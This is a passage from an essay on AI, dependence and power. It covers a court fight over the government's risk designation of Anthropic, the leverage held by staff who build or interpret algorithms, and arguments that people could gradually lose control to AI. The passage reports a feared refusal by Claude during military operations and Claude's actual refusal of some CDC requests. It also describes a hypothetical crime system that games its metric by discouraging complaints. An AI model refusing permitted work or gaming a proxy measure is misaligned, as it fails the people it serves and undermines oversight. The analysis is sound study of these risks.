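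In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second declaration, made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges accepted that it was reasonable to fear Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. They did not require proof that Anthropic intended harm. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November.

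A model's response to an untested situation is a zone of uncertainty that no contract can settle completely. The supplier can influence the response through training, while the customer may be unable to inspect it in advance. The supplier therefore has some potential leverage even if it never makes a threat. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, which supports the government, makes the related argument that a vendor's ability to withhold, change or attach conditions to a critical technology can create a risk even if the vendor has no wish to sabotage anything.

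That is a sound reason for a customer to arrange alternatives, but it applies to other suppliers too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. A model's refusal also does not always mean that someone is exerting leverage. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

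The dispute may also have given the government leverage over other developers. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former officials, who feared that developers would stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to exclusion. An ordinary company lacks this leverage. If it objects to its supplier's terms, it can negotiate or leave, and its position depends mainly on how expensive leaving would be.

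### The people who make the system usable

An organization that buys an AI system still needs staff to set it up, connect it to other programs and explain its results. Some of these staff may gain influence over colleagues who can't do this work.

Bovens and Zouridis argued in 2002 that automation can move discretion from the officials who handle individual cases to the people who design the system. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that gives each of 1,000 applications a risk score, and a designer decides which scores trigger an investigation. If she sets the threshold at 0.7, the office investigates 100 people, and if she sets it at 0.6, it investigates 180. Her choice determines whether 80 more people are investigated, although she will never meet them.

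This is a good deal of power in the ordinary sense, but she can't easily use it to get favours, because she sets one limit for everybody, often months in advance, and can't help one applicant without changing the outcome for others. She is more likely to have leverage over her managers. If they want a different limit and only she knows what else in the system would change with it, they have to take her word for how long the work will take.

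Waardenburg and colleagues have studied another group, staff who interpret algorithms for others. They may be closer to the maintenance workers, because they can vary their help from one case to the next. For example, a hospital manager may have to decide by noon whether to open another ward, but not understand the model's forecast. An analyst can explain it immediately or after the deadline. She can also mention or omit that the model does badly on holiday weekends. The manager would find it hard to prove that the analyst had been unhelpful.

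However, knowledge does not guarantee influence, as the technician in Colmellere's pharmaceutical plant found when managers worked around him for three weeks. An analyst's manager can also ask another AI system to explain the forecast, an option the technician's managers did not have. If the manager believes the explanation, the analyst loses as much leverage whether it is right or wrong. The hospital's managers might then think they depend on her less while making worse decisions.

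Employees of the AI developers are in a stronger position than most. They know how a model was made and may be among the few people who can change it. They can also recognize interests they share with people at other companies. In the appeals case listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. But signing a brief is much less risky than refusing to work, so it does not show how far they would go. Unlike the maintenance workers, they may also be helping to build their own replacement.

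### Losing control when nobody is bargaining

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people can lose control even if no AI system wants power, bargains for control or threatens to withhold its work.

Christiano describes one way this could happen in the first part of *What failure looks like*. AI is especially good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as a fall in reported crime. Training a system to prevent crime itself is harder, because some crimes are never reported. If a police force relied on such a system, complaints might fall because the system discouraged people from making them.

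People could correct the measure when they noticed a problem, and Christiano expects this to work for a while. Eventually society might become too complicated for anyone to see what had gone wrong. People might never all agree that they had lost control, partly because many would still be getting richer. A country that slowed down might fall behind others economically and militarily, so each would have a reason to carry on.

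Emerson's definition of dependence suggests a second way. People have some power over the organizations they work for because those organizations need them. Postal drivers can work to rule only as long as the vans need drivers. If an AI system takes over their work, they lose their advantage even if the system seeks none for itself, because the post office no longer has to care whether they are content. The same might happen to clerks, soldiers and programmers, and whoever directed the AI systems would then have fewer people to persuade.

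Carlier and Davidson report the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection to the argument about measurement. Since the industrial revolution, people seem to have relied increasingly on imperfect measures and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This is a fair reason to doubt that imperfect measures must lead to disaster. It is less reassuring about the second route, because factories, offices and armies still needed very large numbers of people throughout that period, and those people could make trouble if things went badly for them.
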